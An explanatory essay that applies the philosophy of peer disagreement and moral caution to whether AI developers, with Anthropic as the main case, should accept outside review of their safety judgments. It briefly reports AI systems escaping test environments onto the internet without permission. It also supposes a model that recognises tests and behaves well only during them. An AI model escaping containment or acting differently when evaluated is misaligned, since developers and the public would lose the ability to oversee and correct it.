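# Expert disagreement about AI risk as a reason for external checks on developers

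## The question and the ideas it needs

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI systems at or near the limit of current capability. Before it trains, uses or sells access to a system, its leaders make a safety judgment, which is their own conclusion that the risk is low enough to go ahead. Many qualified people persistently reject these judgments. Philosophers call this kind of situation peer disagreement, and they have debated at length how far a reasonable person should give way when equally capable people reach a different answer. For AI, the practical question is whether persistent disagreement about the risk obliges a confident developer to accept outside review, meaning examination of a safety judgment by people the developer does not employ. Outside review can be advisory, or it can be binding, in which case the reviewers can delay or stop what the developer wants to do. Neither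 kind amounts to a halt in AI development, since reviewers may approve a system.

### The statement of November 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has long presented itself as the most responsible company in the field. According to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 after leaving mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a three-sentence rejection of that reputation. The signatories say Anthropic "is not a safe AI company." They accuse it of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI (AI systems that do the work of building better AI systems) while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also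 accuse it of trading on its safety image after quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves itself.

The center also gave details, which are reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). In February Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitments to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling more dangerous models. The center says Anthropic also pitched self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

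Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. The organizers' press release, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), describes "a rare coalition," which is fair. The computer scientist Judea Pearl signed, as did Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AI research society AAAI, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the developer xAI. So did several moral philosophers, three Fields medalists in mathematics, two novelists and a former prime minister of Nepal. Another signatory, Guillaume Verdon, founded e/acc, a movement whose members want companies to build AI as fast as possible.

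Because the signatories are so mixed, their number is poor evidence about risk. A novelist has no special insight into whether an AI system will escape control, and an accelerationist presumably doesn't expect the technology to kill everyone. They all signed a verdict on a company's conduct and candor, which included no estimate of danger. Dan Hendrycks, the center's executive director, described the common ground as worry about "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good." Evidence that qualified people think the danger is greater than Anthropic says has to come from individual signatories and critics.

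Anthropic has defended itself in general terms. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants "a race to the top on safety," in which it would show that a developer can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that rivals have to compete on safety too. The company does not dispute how serious the risks could be. In its share prospectus, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." The Future of Life Institute (2025) also lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and three other co-founders among the signatories of an earlier Center for AI Safety statement on extinction risk from AI.

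So the two sides disagree about how likely disaster is and who gets to decide that it is unlikely enough. Nate Soares, a signatory who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses this in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, writing as So8res (2026). An interviewer asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill all humans, and by Soares's account, the closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong is "not all that high." That is a critic's account of a short remark. Soares also observes that leaders of AI companies regularly acknowledge a sizable chance of catastrophe but continue because they believe they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors.

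If that is right, a developer that calls the risk "low enough to go ahead" may still think it is high in absolute terms, but judge that going ahead is better than leaving the field to others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, similarly argues that a company can be the best one available and still not be good enough. On his reading, Anthropic looks good to people who think the problems are hard but that its methods can solve them, while every developer looks bad to people who think the problems are much harder than that.

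### What a developer decides alone

Three decisions are at issue. The first is whether to start or continue training a more capable system, when nobody yet knows exactly what it will be able to do. The second is whether to let the company's own staff use the finished system, for example to write code for its successor. The public may not know at this stage that the system exists. The third is whether to release the system, either by selling access or by publishing its weights (the numbers that make it up), and which safeguards to attach. The company can withdraw access later, but it cannot recall published weights.

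AI systems can put outsiders at risk before release, though release gets most of the attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI systems had recently broken out of their test environments and got onto the internet without their developers' permission. Some developers now let outside evaluators examine parts of the pre-release process, but the company usually still decides whether to go ahead. Unease about this extends beyond people who want AI to slow down. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the French developer Mistral objected to a handful of companies "deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else." Mistral has a commercial interest in this position, since it publishes its models' weights and wants customers to choose their own safety controls.

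### Credence, peers and two kinds of evidence

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If a pharmacist reads the dose on a handwritten prescription as 10 milligrams and thinks there is about a nine in ten chance that she is right, her credence is about 0.9. A company has no beliefs apart from those of its people, so a developer's credence here means that of whoever makes the decision.

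Her colleague, who has the same training and experience, reads the dose as 70. He is her epistemic peer on what the doctor wrote, meaning that he is about as likely as she is to answer correctly. The doctor's receptionist, after twenty years of reading that handwriting, would be her epistemic superior, and a Saturday assistant in his first week would be her inferior. Each ranking applies only to a particular question. The receptionist has no special knowledge of which drugs are dangerous together. Similarly, an academic might be a developer's superior on whether a monitoring method works in principle but its inferior on what last week's tests found.

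The marks on the paper and the usual dose of the drug are first-order evidence, because they bear directly on the question. Now suppose the pharmacist is ten hours into her shift. Her tiredness is a reason to doubt how well she has read the prescription, even though it has nothing to do with what the doctor wrote. Philosophers use the term "higher-order evidence" for evidence about how well someone has judged the first-order evidence. Her colleague's different reading is also higher-order evidence.

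For a developer, test results on a model are first-order evidence. The share sale is evidence of the other sort. Hiscott and Hendrycks put the sum that Anthropic raised at more than $81 billion, which is a reason to ask how evenly people inside the company would weigh bad news, though it isn't evidence of whether the models are dangerous. Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before resigning, gives a similar reason in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, arguing that believing your company to be the responsible one makes it easier to excuse compromises that keep it ahead. Critics are open to the same sort of doubt because they also have careers and audiences to protect.

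People who hold the same beliefs can also disagree about what to do. Suppose the colleague looks again and agrees, so both pharmacists now have a credence of 0.95 that the dose is 10. He would hand over the bottle, but she would phone the doctor first because she thinks a one-in-twenty chance of a serious overdose justifies a ten-minute wait.

Philosophers disagree about what he should have believed before he looked again. On the conciliatory view, when you find that a peer disagrees with you, you should move your credence towards theirs. In the strongest form of this view, the equal weight view, your peer's opinion counts as much as your own, so if her credence is 0.9 and his is 0.2, both should end up near 0.55.

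On the steadfast view, you may sometimes keep your credence after finding that a peer disagrees. Its defenders argue that if you have in fact read the evidence correctly, you don't have to change your credence just because someone else has misread it.

### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the case for outside review runs as follows.

1. Qualified people persistently disagree about whether the risk is low.
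2. Some of the critics are the developer's epistemic peers, or its superiors.
3. A developer who knows this should be less confident that the risk is low.
4. Someone who lacks that confidence should not proceed on their own judgment alone when lives are at stake.
5. So the developer should accept outside review.

Few people deny step 1 outright, and surveys of AI researchers show a wide spread of opinion. A better objection is that the critics are not all answering the same question. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has criticized Anthropic's safety policy for dwelling on possible future catastrophes at the expense of harm from the chatbots people use now. She and Soares both reject the company's judgment, but it isn't obvious that they both think catastrophe is more likely than the company does.

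A developer will usually want to dispute step 2 on the grounds that its staff have seen the test results and the failures, and most critics have not. This reply doesn't easily fit Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after, by his own account, three years of research there and at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported his charge that both companies care more about beating their competitors than about safety. Zarkesh is another insider. Both cases are weak evidence, though. A head of research infrastructure need not have seen more of the safety evidence than an informed outsider, and two resignations from a company of more than 5,000 people don't show what the rest believe. Nolan also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who says many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. That claim is directly about the danger,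 but it is secondhand, and Adler doesn't say who the researchers are or how much they have seen.

Holders of the steadfast view deny step 3, at least for a developer that has read its evidence well. They can grant that Coxon was as well placed as anyone and still say that he was wrong. The step makes a large difference if the equal weight view is correct. In an invented example, a developer puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent and a peer puts it at 20 percent. Averaging the two gives 10.5 percent, about ten times the developer's original estimate.

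Someone can accept all of that and still reject step 4, which is about action. The pharmacist's phone call delays the patient by ten minutes. A developer that waits may lose its place to a less careful rival, which, on Anthropic's founding premise, would make everyone less safe. This is probably the most important difference between the two cases, and the race-to-the-top defense depends on it. Soares, who has no confident answer on whether joining such a race is moral, replies that a company that joins takes on a duty to do everything it can to change the circumstances that force the choice.

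Step 5 has opponents on both sides. More than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the share sale to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and they consider a review that might end in approval too weak. Others doubt that reviewers would judge any better than the developer does. The pharmacist who can't read a prescription can phone the doctor, who knows what he wrote. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about a new AI system, so an outside reviewer may only add another uncertain judgment based on the same evidence.

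A developer can also reach step 5 without step 3. Amodei seems to have done so. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted his calls for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced systems before release, and nothing suggests that he made them because he lost confidence in Anthropic. His critics question the value of the company's support for regulation. Mowshowitz thought a leaked Anthropic draft bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden. Vetting before release would also leave training and internal use as they are now. Still, any developer could reach step 5 this way. One that starts at 1 percent and never changes that estimate may think that the people who would die if it is wrong should have some say, or that its rivals are just as sure of themselves and no government will write a rule for them alone.

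## The conciliatory case: disagreement should lower a developer's confidence

The third step of the argument is that a developer who knows it has competent critics should be less confident that the risk is low. Philosophers who hold the conciliatory view defend this step, starting with cases in which nobody has much to lose by admitting a mistake.

### The restaurant bill and the thermometers

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines being one of five friends who add a 20 percent tip to a restaurant bill and split the total evenly. He does the sum in his head and gets $43 each, but one of the others gets $45. The two of them have done this many times, and she has been right as often as he has when they disagreed. Neither is unusually tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen concludes that he should become much less confident in $43 and give the two answers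 roughly equal credence, rather than settle on $44, which neither of them got.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives a similar example. Two people in the same room have equally reliable thermometers, one reading 75 and the other 72. The person whose thermometer reads 72 would be foolish to insist on that temperature just because she is holding that thermometer.

Christensen argues that a person has no extra reason to trust her own reasoning just because she, unlike a thermometer, can feel its force. In his example, two weather forecasters have the same data and equally good records, but one ends up 55 percent confident of rain and the other 45 percent. If asked beforehand who would more likely be wrong if they disagreed, each would have said that both were equally likely. Each also knew that she would find her own reasoning convincing, so when she does, she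 learns nothing that she hadn't already allowed for.

The friends at the restaurant know their track records because a calculator can settle who was right. A developer and its critics have no such record on AI catastrophes, since none has happened. The developer therefore can't be sure that its critics are its peers, but according to the encyclopedia, this uncertainty probably makes no difference. Two people almost never weigh exactly the same, but if you can't tell which of them is heavier, you should make the same decisions as you would if their weights were equal. Likewise, a developer needs a positive reason to think it is better placed than its critics before it can favor its own opinion.

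### Three claims and the reasons for them

The equal weight view combines three claims, which the encyclopedia calls Defeat, Equal Weight and Independence.

Defeat is the claim that a peer's disagreement gives you a reason to think you are mistaken. The argument for it is that when you have no opinion on a question, a reliable person's testimony is a reason to believe their answer, and it would be strange if it stopped being a reason once you had an opinion. You always knew that a peer might disagree, but when one actually does, you learn that at least one of you is wrong.

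Richard Feldman, another early defender of conciliation, describes two people with equally good eyesight looking out over a college quad. One seems to see the dean standing in the middle, and the other sees nobody. Feldman thinks both should lose confidence, even though neither can show the other their experience. Lougheed (2019) summarizes the conclusion he drew from such cases: you should suspend judgment about any belief on which a peer disagrees with you.

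Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, apply the same idea to AI. Their example is someone who is highly confident that a system reliably detects hate speech and then learns that a trusted collaborator is much less confident. They say this disagreement is a reason to revise the estimate of the system's reliability, and that anyone deciding whether to deploy a system needs accurate estimates of this kind.

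Equal Weight is the claim that you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that denying this leads to absurdity. Suppose a developer disagrees with an equally able outside group about fifty technical questions, and nobody ever finds out who was right. If the developer is entitled to be 70 percent confident that it was right each time, it is also entitled to conclude that it was right on about 35 of the fifty, and therefore that it has better judgment than the group, even though it has not checked a single answer.

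Christensen gives a simpler argument, in which a doctor is 65 percent confident in one diagnosis and his colleague is 65 percent confident in another. He knows from experience that she is slightly more reliable than he is. If you were the patient, you would want him to treat you for what she thinks you have. So he should favor her diagnosis if she is even slightly more reliable, and give both diagnoses equal weight if they are equally reliable.

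Independence is the claim that your reasons for discounting a peer must not depend on the reasoning that the two of you disagree about. Christensen writes in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* that the rule is meant to block replies of the form "she says it's false, but it's true, so she's wrong." Even a novice could use that reply to dismiss a roomful of experts.

### What a developer may say about its critics

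A developer might say that its critics are wrong because its tests show the model is safe. Suppose its staff ran 2,000 trials in which the model had a chance to sabotage their work, and it never did. The critics accept the result, but they doubt that a model able to recognize a test would misbehave during one. The two sides disagree about whether clean trials show that the model is safe, so the developer can't assume that they do to show that the critics have reasoned badly. Similarly, Christensen can't say that his friend must have made a mistake because the answer is $43.

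A developer can respect Independence and still give reasons to discount a critic. It can point out that the critic has not seen the results, or makes a living from raising alarm, because neither point assumes that the company has interpreted its tests correctly. It can also appeal to past predictions. A critic who gave each of twenty releases a 20 percent chance of disaster expected about four disasters, and the company can fairly count it against him that none occurred. It can't fairly count this against a critic who thought those models were too weak to do much harm and who worries about self-improving systems that don't exist yet.

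The company has to apply these tests to itself too. In *More Hope for Conciliationism*, Justin (2025) describes a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her co-pilot points out that at their altitude they may be short of oxygen. A lack of oxygen impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed, and pilots in that state get such calculations right only half the time. She can't answer him by citing her certainty about the fuel. If commercial pressure distorts judgment inside a developer, it presumably works the same way, and the staff's sincere confidence is no evidence that they are unaffected.

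Some disagreements are easier to dismiss. If Christensen's friend had said that each person owed $450, more than the whole bill, he could have kept his answer, because he had checked it against common sense, which is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and she evidently hadn't. High confidence alone would not have been enough. In another of his cases, a friend holds one ticket in a million-ticket lottery. He adds up the numbers printed on it, finds that the total doesn't match the winning number, and is all but certain that she has lost. She adds them up too and says she has won. His confidence should fall a long way, because both of them relied on the same kind of addition. A developer could dismiss a critic who claimed that a model had emailed itself out of a computer with no network connection, but safety tests on a new kind of system are not reliable enough to justify dismissing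 people this way.

Philosophers disagree about how much Independence requires you to set aside. Justin imagines a copy editor whose well-educated colleague says that the Black Death never happened. On a strict reading of Independence, she would have to ignore all her evidence about the plague when judging how far to trust him, which seems absurd. Justin proposes that she set aside only the reasoning that the disagreement calls into question, which here is common historical knowledge. She could still rely on a magazine article about the plague that her colleague hasn't read. This version is more favorable to developers, because a company could still cite incident reports that its critics haven't seen, and defenders of the steadfast view put great weight on private evidence. But Justin admits that it is unclear which reasoning a disagreement calls into question, and a company shouldn't be the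 only one to decide.

### Combining 0.12 percent with 20 percent

Suppose a developer puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.12 percent, and a critic it considers a peer puts it at 20 percent. Researchers found roughly these estimates in two groups of forecasters, one skeptical and one worried. The simple average is 10.06 percent, about 84 times the developer's figure.

Another rule takes the geometric mean of the developer's and critic's odds, which is the square root of their product. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The developer's odds are 0.0012 and the critic's are 0.25, so the geometric mean is about 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7 percent. This is 14 times the developer's estimate but about a sixth of the plain average. A company willing to accept any risk below 5 percent would go ahead under this rule but not under plain averaging.

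The rules differ because they rest on different assumptions about the mistake. The plain average suits a developer that thinks one of the two figures is right but has no idea which. A one-in-two chance that the risk is 20 percent makes the overall risk at least 10 percent, even if the developer's own figure is one in a million.

The geometric mean suits a developer that thinks both sides have misjudged the strength of the evidence by about the same factor, in opposite directions. But it gives extreme confidence a large effect, which is a serious drawback when the dispute is about whether the developer is overconfident. If the developer had said one in a million, the result would be 0.05 percent, and if it had said zero, the result would be zero whatever the critic said.

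Averaging can also produce credences that don't add up to 100 percent. Jehle and Fitelson, whose argument Justin discusses, showed that this can happen when two people are peers on only some of the possibilities. Say the developer gives 99 percent to no serious harm, 0.88 percent to a limited accident and 0.12 percent to a catastrophe. If it accepts the critic as a peer only on catastrophes and averages that figure alone, its total comes to about 110 percent. It then has to lower the other figures, and averaging doesn't determine how.

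The order in which a developer meets its critics can also affect its final estimate, as the encyclopedia notes. If it averages its estimate first with a critic's 20 percent and then with another's 1 percent, it ends at about 5.5 percent. The opposite order gives about 10.3 percent. Averaging all three estimates at once avoids this problem and gives 7 percent.

Giving a peer's opinion equal weight doesn't always mean averaging it with your own. Christensen describes someone who is 92 percent confident of a claim, having allowed for the chance of a mistake, and who then learns that a peer is 91 percent confident. His confidence should rise, because someone as capable as he is has reached nearly the same answer, whereas averaging would lower it slightly. A developer can therefore be justified in becoming more confident after a review if its reviewers agree with it.

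A Bayesian would treat the critic's opinion as evidence. The developer estimates how much more likely the critic would be to give this warning if a catastrophe were coming than if it weren't, and multiplies its odds of catastrophe by that ratio. If the warning is four times as likely when a catastrophe is coming, the developer's estimate rises from 0.12 percent to 0.48 percent. If the critic would say 20 percent about any new model, the warning isn't evidence of danger. The ratio would have to be 14 to raise the estimate to 1.7 percent, and 93 to raise it to 10 percent. A developer that takes the plain average therefore treats its critic as a very good detector of catastrophes.

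However, this calculation favors the developer's own opinion, because it starts from 0.12 percent and treats only the critic as fallible. Elga's version of equal weight avoids this by going back to before the developer had formed an opinion. In the formulation that *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* quotes, your probability should equal your "prior conditional probability" in the claim, given what you have since learned about how you and your adviser evaluated it. In practice, before testing begins, the company's leaders could write down how likely they would consider a catastrophe if their own team estimated 0.12 percent and an equally good outside team estimated 20 percent. If the teams then produce those estimates, the leaders should adopt the probability they wrote down. The method doesn't supply a number, but leaders who really thought the teams were equally good would be unlikely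 to write down 0.12 percent.

*The Epistemology of Disagreement: Why Not Bayesianism?* points out that a Bayesian method can also cover people who aren't peers and opinions that depend on one another. Ten critics who took their estimates from the same essay count for little more than one, and the same goes for colleagues who learned to think about risk in the same company. The Bayesian method is therefore the best justified of the three, but also the hardest to use, because nobody knows how often warnings like these come before a catastrophe.

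### When the safety argument may be wrong

A developer that claims a risk of 1 in 10,000 has usually reached the figure by an argument from test results, safeguards and assumptions about how people will use the system. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, such a figure is only the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. They give a formula for the overall risk, in which X is the disaster and A is the argument's being sound:

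P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that." Suppose the developer claims a risk of 1 in 10,000 and is 90 percent confident that its argument is sound. Suppose also that the risk would be 5 percent if the argument failed. The first product is 0.0001 × 0.9, or 0.009 percent. The second is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5 percent. The total is about 0.5 percent, roughly fifty times the claimed risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the developer lowered its claimed risk to 1 in a million, the total would still be about 0.5 percent.

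Disagreement raises the risk estimate by lowering P(A). If a qualified critic examines the argument and isn't persuaded, the developer has a reason to trust it less. At 70 percent trust the total risk is 1.5 percent, and at 50 percent it is 2.5 percent. With these figures the total can't exceed 5 percent, however many critics object. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent must therefore think the system would be more dangerous than the developer assumes if the argument failed. A critic with 50 percent trust in the argument who thought the risk would otherwise be 40 percent would arrive at almost exactly 20 percent. The two sides can see what to argue about if they break their estimates down this way, but not if they only average them.

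Ord and colleagues meant the formula for any disaster that would be very bad but is thought to be very unlikely, and they used particle physics as a test case. Some people worried that particle collisions might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. An influential analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an accelerator in the United States, put this risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated risk. The analysis did contain a mistake. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions of the same kind. When the accelerator had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that anyone alive to consider the question would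 find that their planet had survived, even in a universe where most planets hadn't.

Physicists have continued to quote extremely low risks. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, spoke in Oxford of probabilities below 1 in 10^40. No human argument is anywhere near that reliable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physicists can at least reason from well-tested theories, while AI developers have no comparable theory of when a model that behaves well in tests will behave well elsewhere. Placing 90 percent trust in a safety argument for AI may therefore be generous.

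A mistake in a developer's argument could mean that the true risk is either lower or higher than it claimed. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the accelerator argument, the estimated risk fell to less than one in a trillion per year. But if a developer claims a risk of 1 in 10,000, the true risk can be at most 0.01 percentage points lower, while it could be much higher. The average risk over all the ways the argument could fail will therefore almost certainly be higher than the claim.

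The 5 percent is a guess, and it is the weakest part of the calculation. If the risk after a failed argument were only 0.1 percent, the total would be about 0.02 percent, just twice what the developer claimed. Ord and colleagues concede that this term is the hardest to estimate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough, contested expert probabilities for AI on the grounds that a choice has to be made anyway and doing nothing is also a choice. That seems right, but it means a developer should explain why it thinks a failed argument would be harmless, since the total depends so heavily on that assumption.

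A second, independent argument can greatly reduce the risk. If each argument has a 10 percent chance of failing, both fail only 1 percent of the time, and the total in the example drops to about 0.06 percent. The Large Hadron Collider analysis used this approach, arguing that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones could not shed their electric charge in the way a dangerous scenario required, and that the survival of dense stars ruled out the remaining fast-growing kind. A developer could similarly argue both that its model would not try to cause harm and that its safeguards would stop it if it did. But if both arguments rest on the same tests, one mistake could invalidate both.

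### Whether the view defeats itself

Many able philosophers reject the conciliatory view, so by its own standard, a philosopher who holds it should become less confident of it. A developer might then ask why it should follow a principle that even the principle's defenders ought to doubt. Justin discusses Dixon's 2024 version of this objection, which argues that peers who disagree about a claim should suspend belief in it, and that since peers disagree about conciliation, they should suspend belief in conciliation.

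In a later paper that the encyclopedia describes, Elga replies that a conciliatory rule should make an exception for itself, because any fundamental rule about what to believe has to be dogmatic about its own correctness. Some philosophers find this arbitrary, and it would be awkward to tell a company to lower its confidence because of a rule that doesn't apply to itself. Still, Elga's reason applies only to the most basic rules of belief, so a developer couldn't claim the same exemption for its testing methods.

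*Are Conciliatory Views of Disagreement Self-Defeating?* (Matheson 2015) defends conciliation against several forms of the self-defeat objection, while modifying how people should understand the view. The encyclopedia entry, which Matheson co-wrote, also distinguishes between a view that is false and one that people can't reasonably believe in certain circumstances. It borrows Christensen's example of the principle that you shouldn't go on believing something you have thought about for ten minutes if a thousand better-informed people have thought about it at length and all independently reached the opposite conclusion. If a thousand experts rejected that principle in the same way, it would require you to stop believing it, but that possibility is hardly a reason to think the principle is false now.

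Justin replies that Dixon's argument works only if disagreement always requires people to suspend belief. With credences, it may require much less. If nine philosophers have a credence of 0.8 in the conciliatory view and a tenth has a credence of 0.1, the average is 0.73, and all ten can still think the view is probably true. So the view needn't defeat itself. Whether it does depends on what philosophers actually think, and by Justin's own account its reception has been largely negative. Christensen told the interview site 3:16 AM that he suspects he is "a bit more confident in Conciliationism" than he should be by its standard.

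Another objection is that conciliation would leave people unable to believe anything interesting. Christensen answers that peers agree on most of mathematics and science, and disagree most where the evidence is thin or people are bad at judging it. How much risk future AI systems pose is a question of that kind, so people who are very sure of the answer are probably too sure.

Ord and colleagues faced a version of the self-defeat problem, because their argument about flawed arguments also applies to their own paper. They imagine a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. In their example, the formula had raised a reported risk of one in a billion to one in a million. Even with a 90 percent chance that the formula is wrong, the risk is about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

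A developer can do the same with conciliation. Suppose it gives the conciliatory view only a 10 percent chance of being right, and would otherwise keep its estimate at 0.12 percent. If conciliating means taking the plain average, its overall estimate rises to about 1.1 percent, nine times the original. With the geometric rule, it rises to about 0.28 percent. A committed defender of the steadfast view would refuse to do this calculation, because weighting rival theories of disagreement by their probabilities concedes something to the other side. But a developer that is merely unsure which philosophers are right can't use their dispute as a reason to stay at 0.12 percent.

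## From lower confidence to a duty to accept outside review

A developer might raise its estimate of the risk of disaster from 0.12 percent to 1.7 percent out of respect for its critics. This change in belief doesn't by itself determine what the developer should do. If it was willing to accept any risk below 5 percent, it can still release the model as planned.

What someone should do also depends on what is at stake and what the alternatives are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill is a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve it but won't cure it. One of drugs B and C would cure it and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. She should prescribe A, even though she is certain that it isn't the best drug for him. Likewise,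 a developer can't justify refusing a review just because it will probably prove unnecessary.

### The principle of moral caution

Matheson (2016), in *Moral Caution and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, proposes a principle that connects doubt to action. It covers someone who has considered whether a particular act would be wrong in her circumstances. She morally should not do it if both of these are true:

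- She ought either to believe that the act is a serious moral wrong or to suspend judgment about whether it is.
- She knows that refraining from the act is not morally wrong.

Suspending judgment about a claim means neither believing nor disbelieving it. The principle depends on what a developer ought to believe, so being sincerely sure of itself doesn't exempt the developer. But the developer doesn't have to suspend judgment merely because nobody has proved the act harmless. Matheson treats acts as innocent until there is some positive reason to think they are wrong.

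The main example comes from Matheson's *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement* (2021). Vlad is operating a car crusher at a junkyard. He has just loaded a car when his friend Lola screams that her daughter had climbed into it. Another friend, Marco, hasn't seen the girl but is quite sure she isn't in there. Vlad should suspend judgment about whether the car is empty, and therefore about whether crushing it now would be seriously wrong. He knows that leaving the car alone isn't wrong. So he would do wrong if he crushed it before finding out, even if it turned out to be empty.

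Vlad can crush a car once he has looked inside and found nobody, because he then has no reason to suspend judgment. The principle therefore supports checking before acting, which for a developer means review rather than a halt. Matheson also imagines a man called Uri, who has a second remote control and may crush the car because he knows it is empty. A developer that says it has seen decisive evidence its critics haven't is claiming to be in Uri's position.

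### How much disagreement is enough

Matheson distinguishes three states of opinion on questions with many experts. In full consensus, every relevant expert agrees. In partial consensus, a few dissent but one view clearly dominates, as when 98 of 100 dentists say that flossing is good for your teeth. In disarray, expert opinion is too dispersed for any view to dominate. His example is whether beef should be taxed. Matheson doesn't count disagreement among the general public, so he classes the reality of climate change as a partial consensus.

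If you know there is a partial consensus, you can reasonably adopt the dominant view without studying the evidence. If you know the experts are widely divided, Matheson thinks you should suspend judgment, even if you are an expert yourself. In his version of the restaurant bill example, five friends calculate that each person owes $33, four say $27 and two say $31, so none of them should stick to their own answer. But if nine friends get $37 and one gets $39, the one who got $39 has probably made a mistake. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *The epistemology of moral disagreement*, counts opinion as substantially divided when the split is between roughly 40/60 and 60/40.

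Matheson's principle may seem not to apply even if expert opinion on AI risk is in disarray, which is a question for surveys. A developer that averages its estimate of the chance of catastrophe with a critic's and gets 10 percent still thinks a catastrophe is unlikely. Matheson says an act with an 89 percent chance of being permissible isn't risky enough for his principle to forbid. If release is wrong only when it leads to catastrophe, this release has a 90 percent chance of being permissible.

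This reasoning confuses the chance of a disaster with the chance that the act is wrong. Driving through a red light will probably hurt nobody, but it is certainly wrong, because it endangers other people. Similarly, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent can be nearly certain that releasing the system would be seriously wrong. The developer therefore has to ask whether the risk is large enough to make release reckless. Experts whose estimates range from 0.12 percent to 20 percent could disagree sharply about that, even if nearly all of them expect the system to do no harm.

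### Whether the developer may hold back

Vlad gives up nothing important by waiting, but a developer may say that people will die if it delays, because its model would speed up medical research, or that a less careful rival will take the lead. If so, the developer may not know that holding back is permissible.

Matheson accepts that his principle doesn't apply to cases like this. He gives the example of cancer research on animals, which some experts consider seriously wrong. Others think it would be seriously wrong to stop, given the lives that the research might save. Since researchers can't know that either choice is permissible, they have no cautious option. To have the same effect, the developer's argument about delay only has to be plausible enough that the developer can't know it is false. Disagreement about delay can therefore exempt a developer from the principle, even though disagreement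 about safety helps to make the principle apply.

However, a developer can often release a model next month instead of today. Waiting for a review delays it by a few weeks, whereas researchers who give up animal experiments lose everything those experiments would have taught them. Matheson describes people at a bonfire who receive a closed crate labeled "living organisms." It might contain cacti, rabbits or a child, so they must look inside before they burn it. He thinks they must look even if the crate holds diseased cacti and the disease spreads in the meantime.

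That example favors caution, because a plant disease is trivial compared with a child's death. Suppose instead that a model would save 100 lives a day and a review would take 30 days. The delay would result in 3,000 deaths, and nobody could know whether it was permissible without asking how many lives the review might save. If the review cut the chance of an accident that would kill a million people by half a percentage point, it would save 5,000 lives on average. The developer should then wait, but only because the review would save more lives than the delay would lose.

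Other versions of the principle have different problems. In the 2021 paper, Matheson offers a weaker one that applies only if refraining has no significant moral cost to the agent. Lost revenue alone presumably wouldn't count as a moral cost, but failing to save lives might. Cosker-Rowland discusses a stronger principle, on which an act is impermissible unless you are justified in believing it permissible. For example, a police officer at a shooting range may not fire unless she is justified in believing that no cleaner is behind the targets. A developer couldn't escape this principle by pointing to a rival. But if experts were deeply divided over both release and delay, the principle would forbid both, leaving the developer no permissible option. Cosker-Rowland suggests that it may need an exception for extreme costs.

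Matheson also denies that moral caution supports legal bans. Experts usually disagree about whether to outlaw a controversial practice, so a legislator has no option known to be permissible. By the same reasoning, moral caution might give a developer a duty to seek review, but justifying a law that requires review would take further premises.

### Weatherson's objection

Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, rejects principles of this kind altogether. He compares two women. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that probably contains sweetener but might contain arsenic. Martha has studied the arguments about eating meat and is almost certain it is permissible. Weatherson agrees that Carla would do wrong by using the bottle. But he thinks that if eating meat is in fact permissible, Martha does nothing wrong by ordering a steak.

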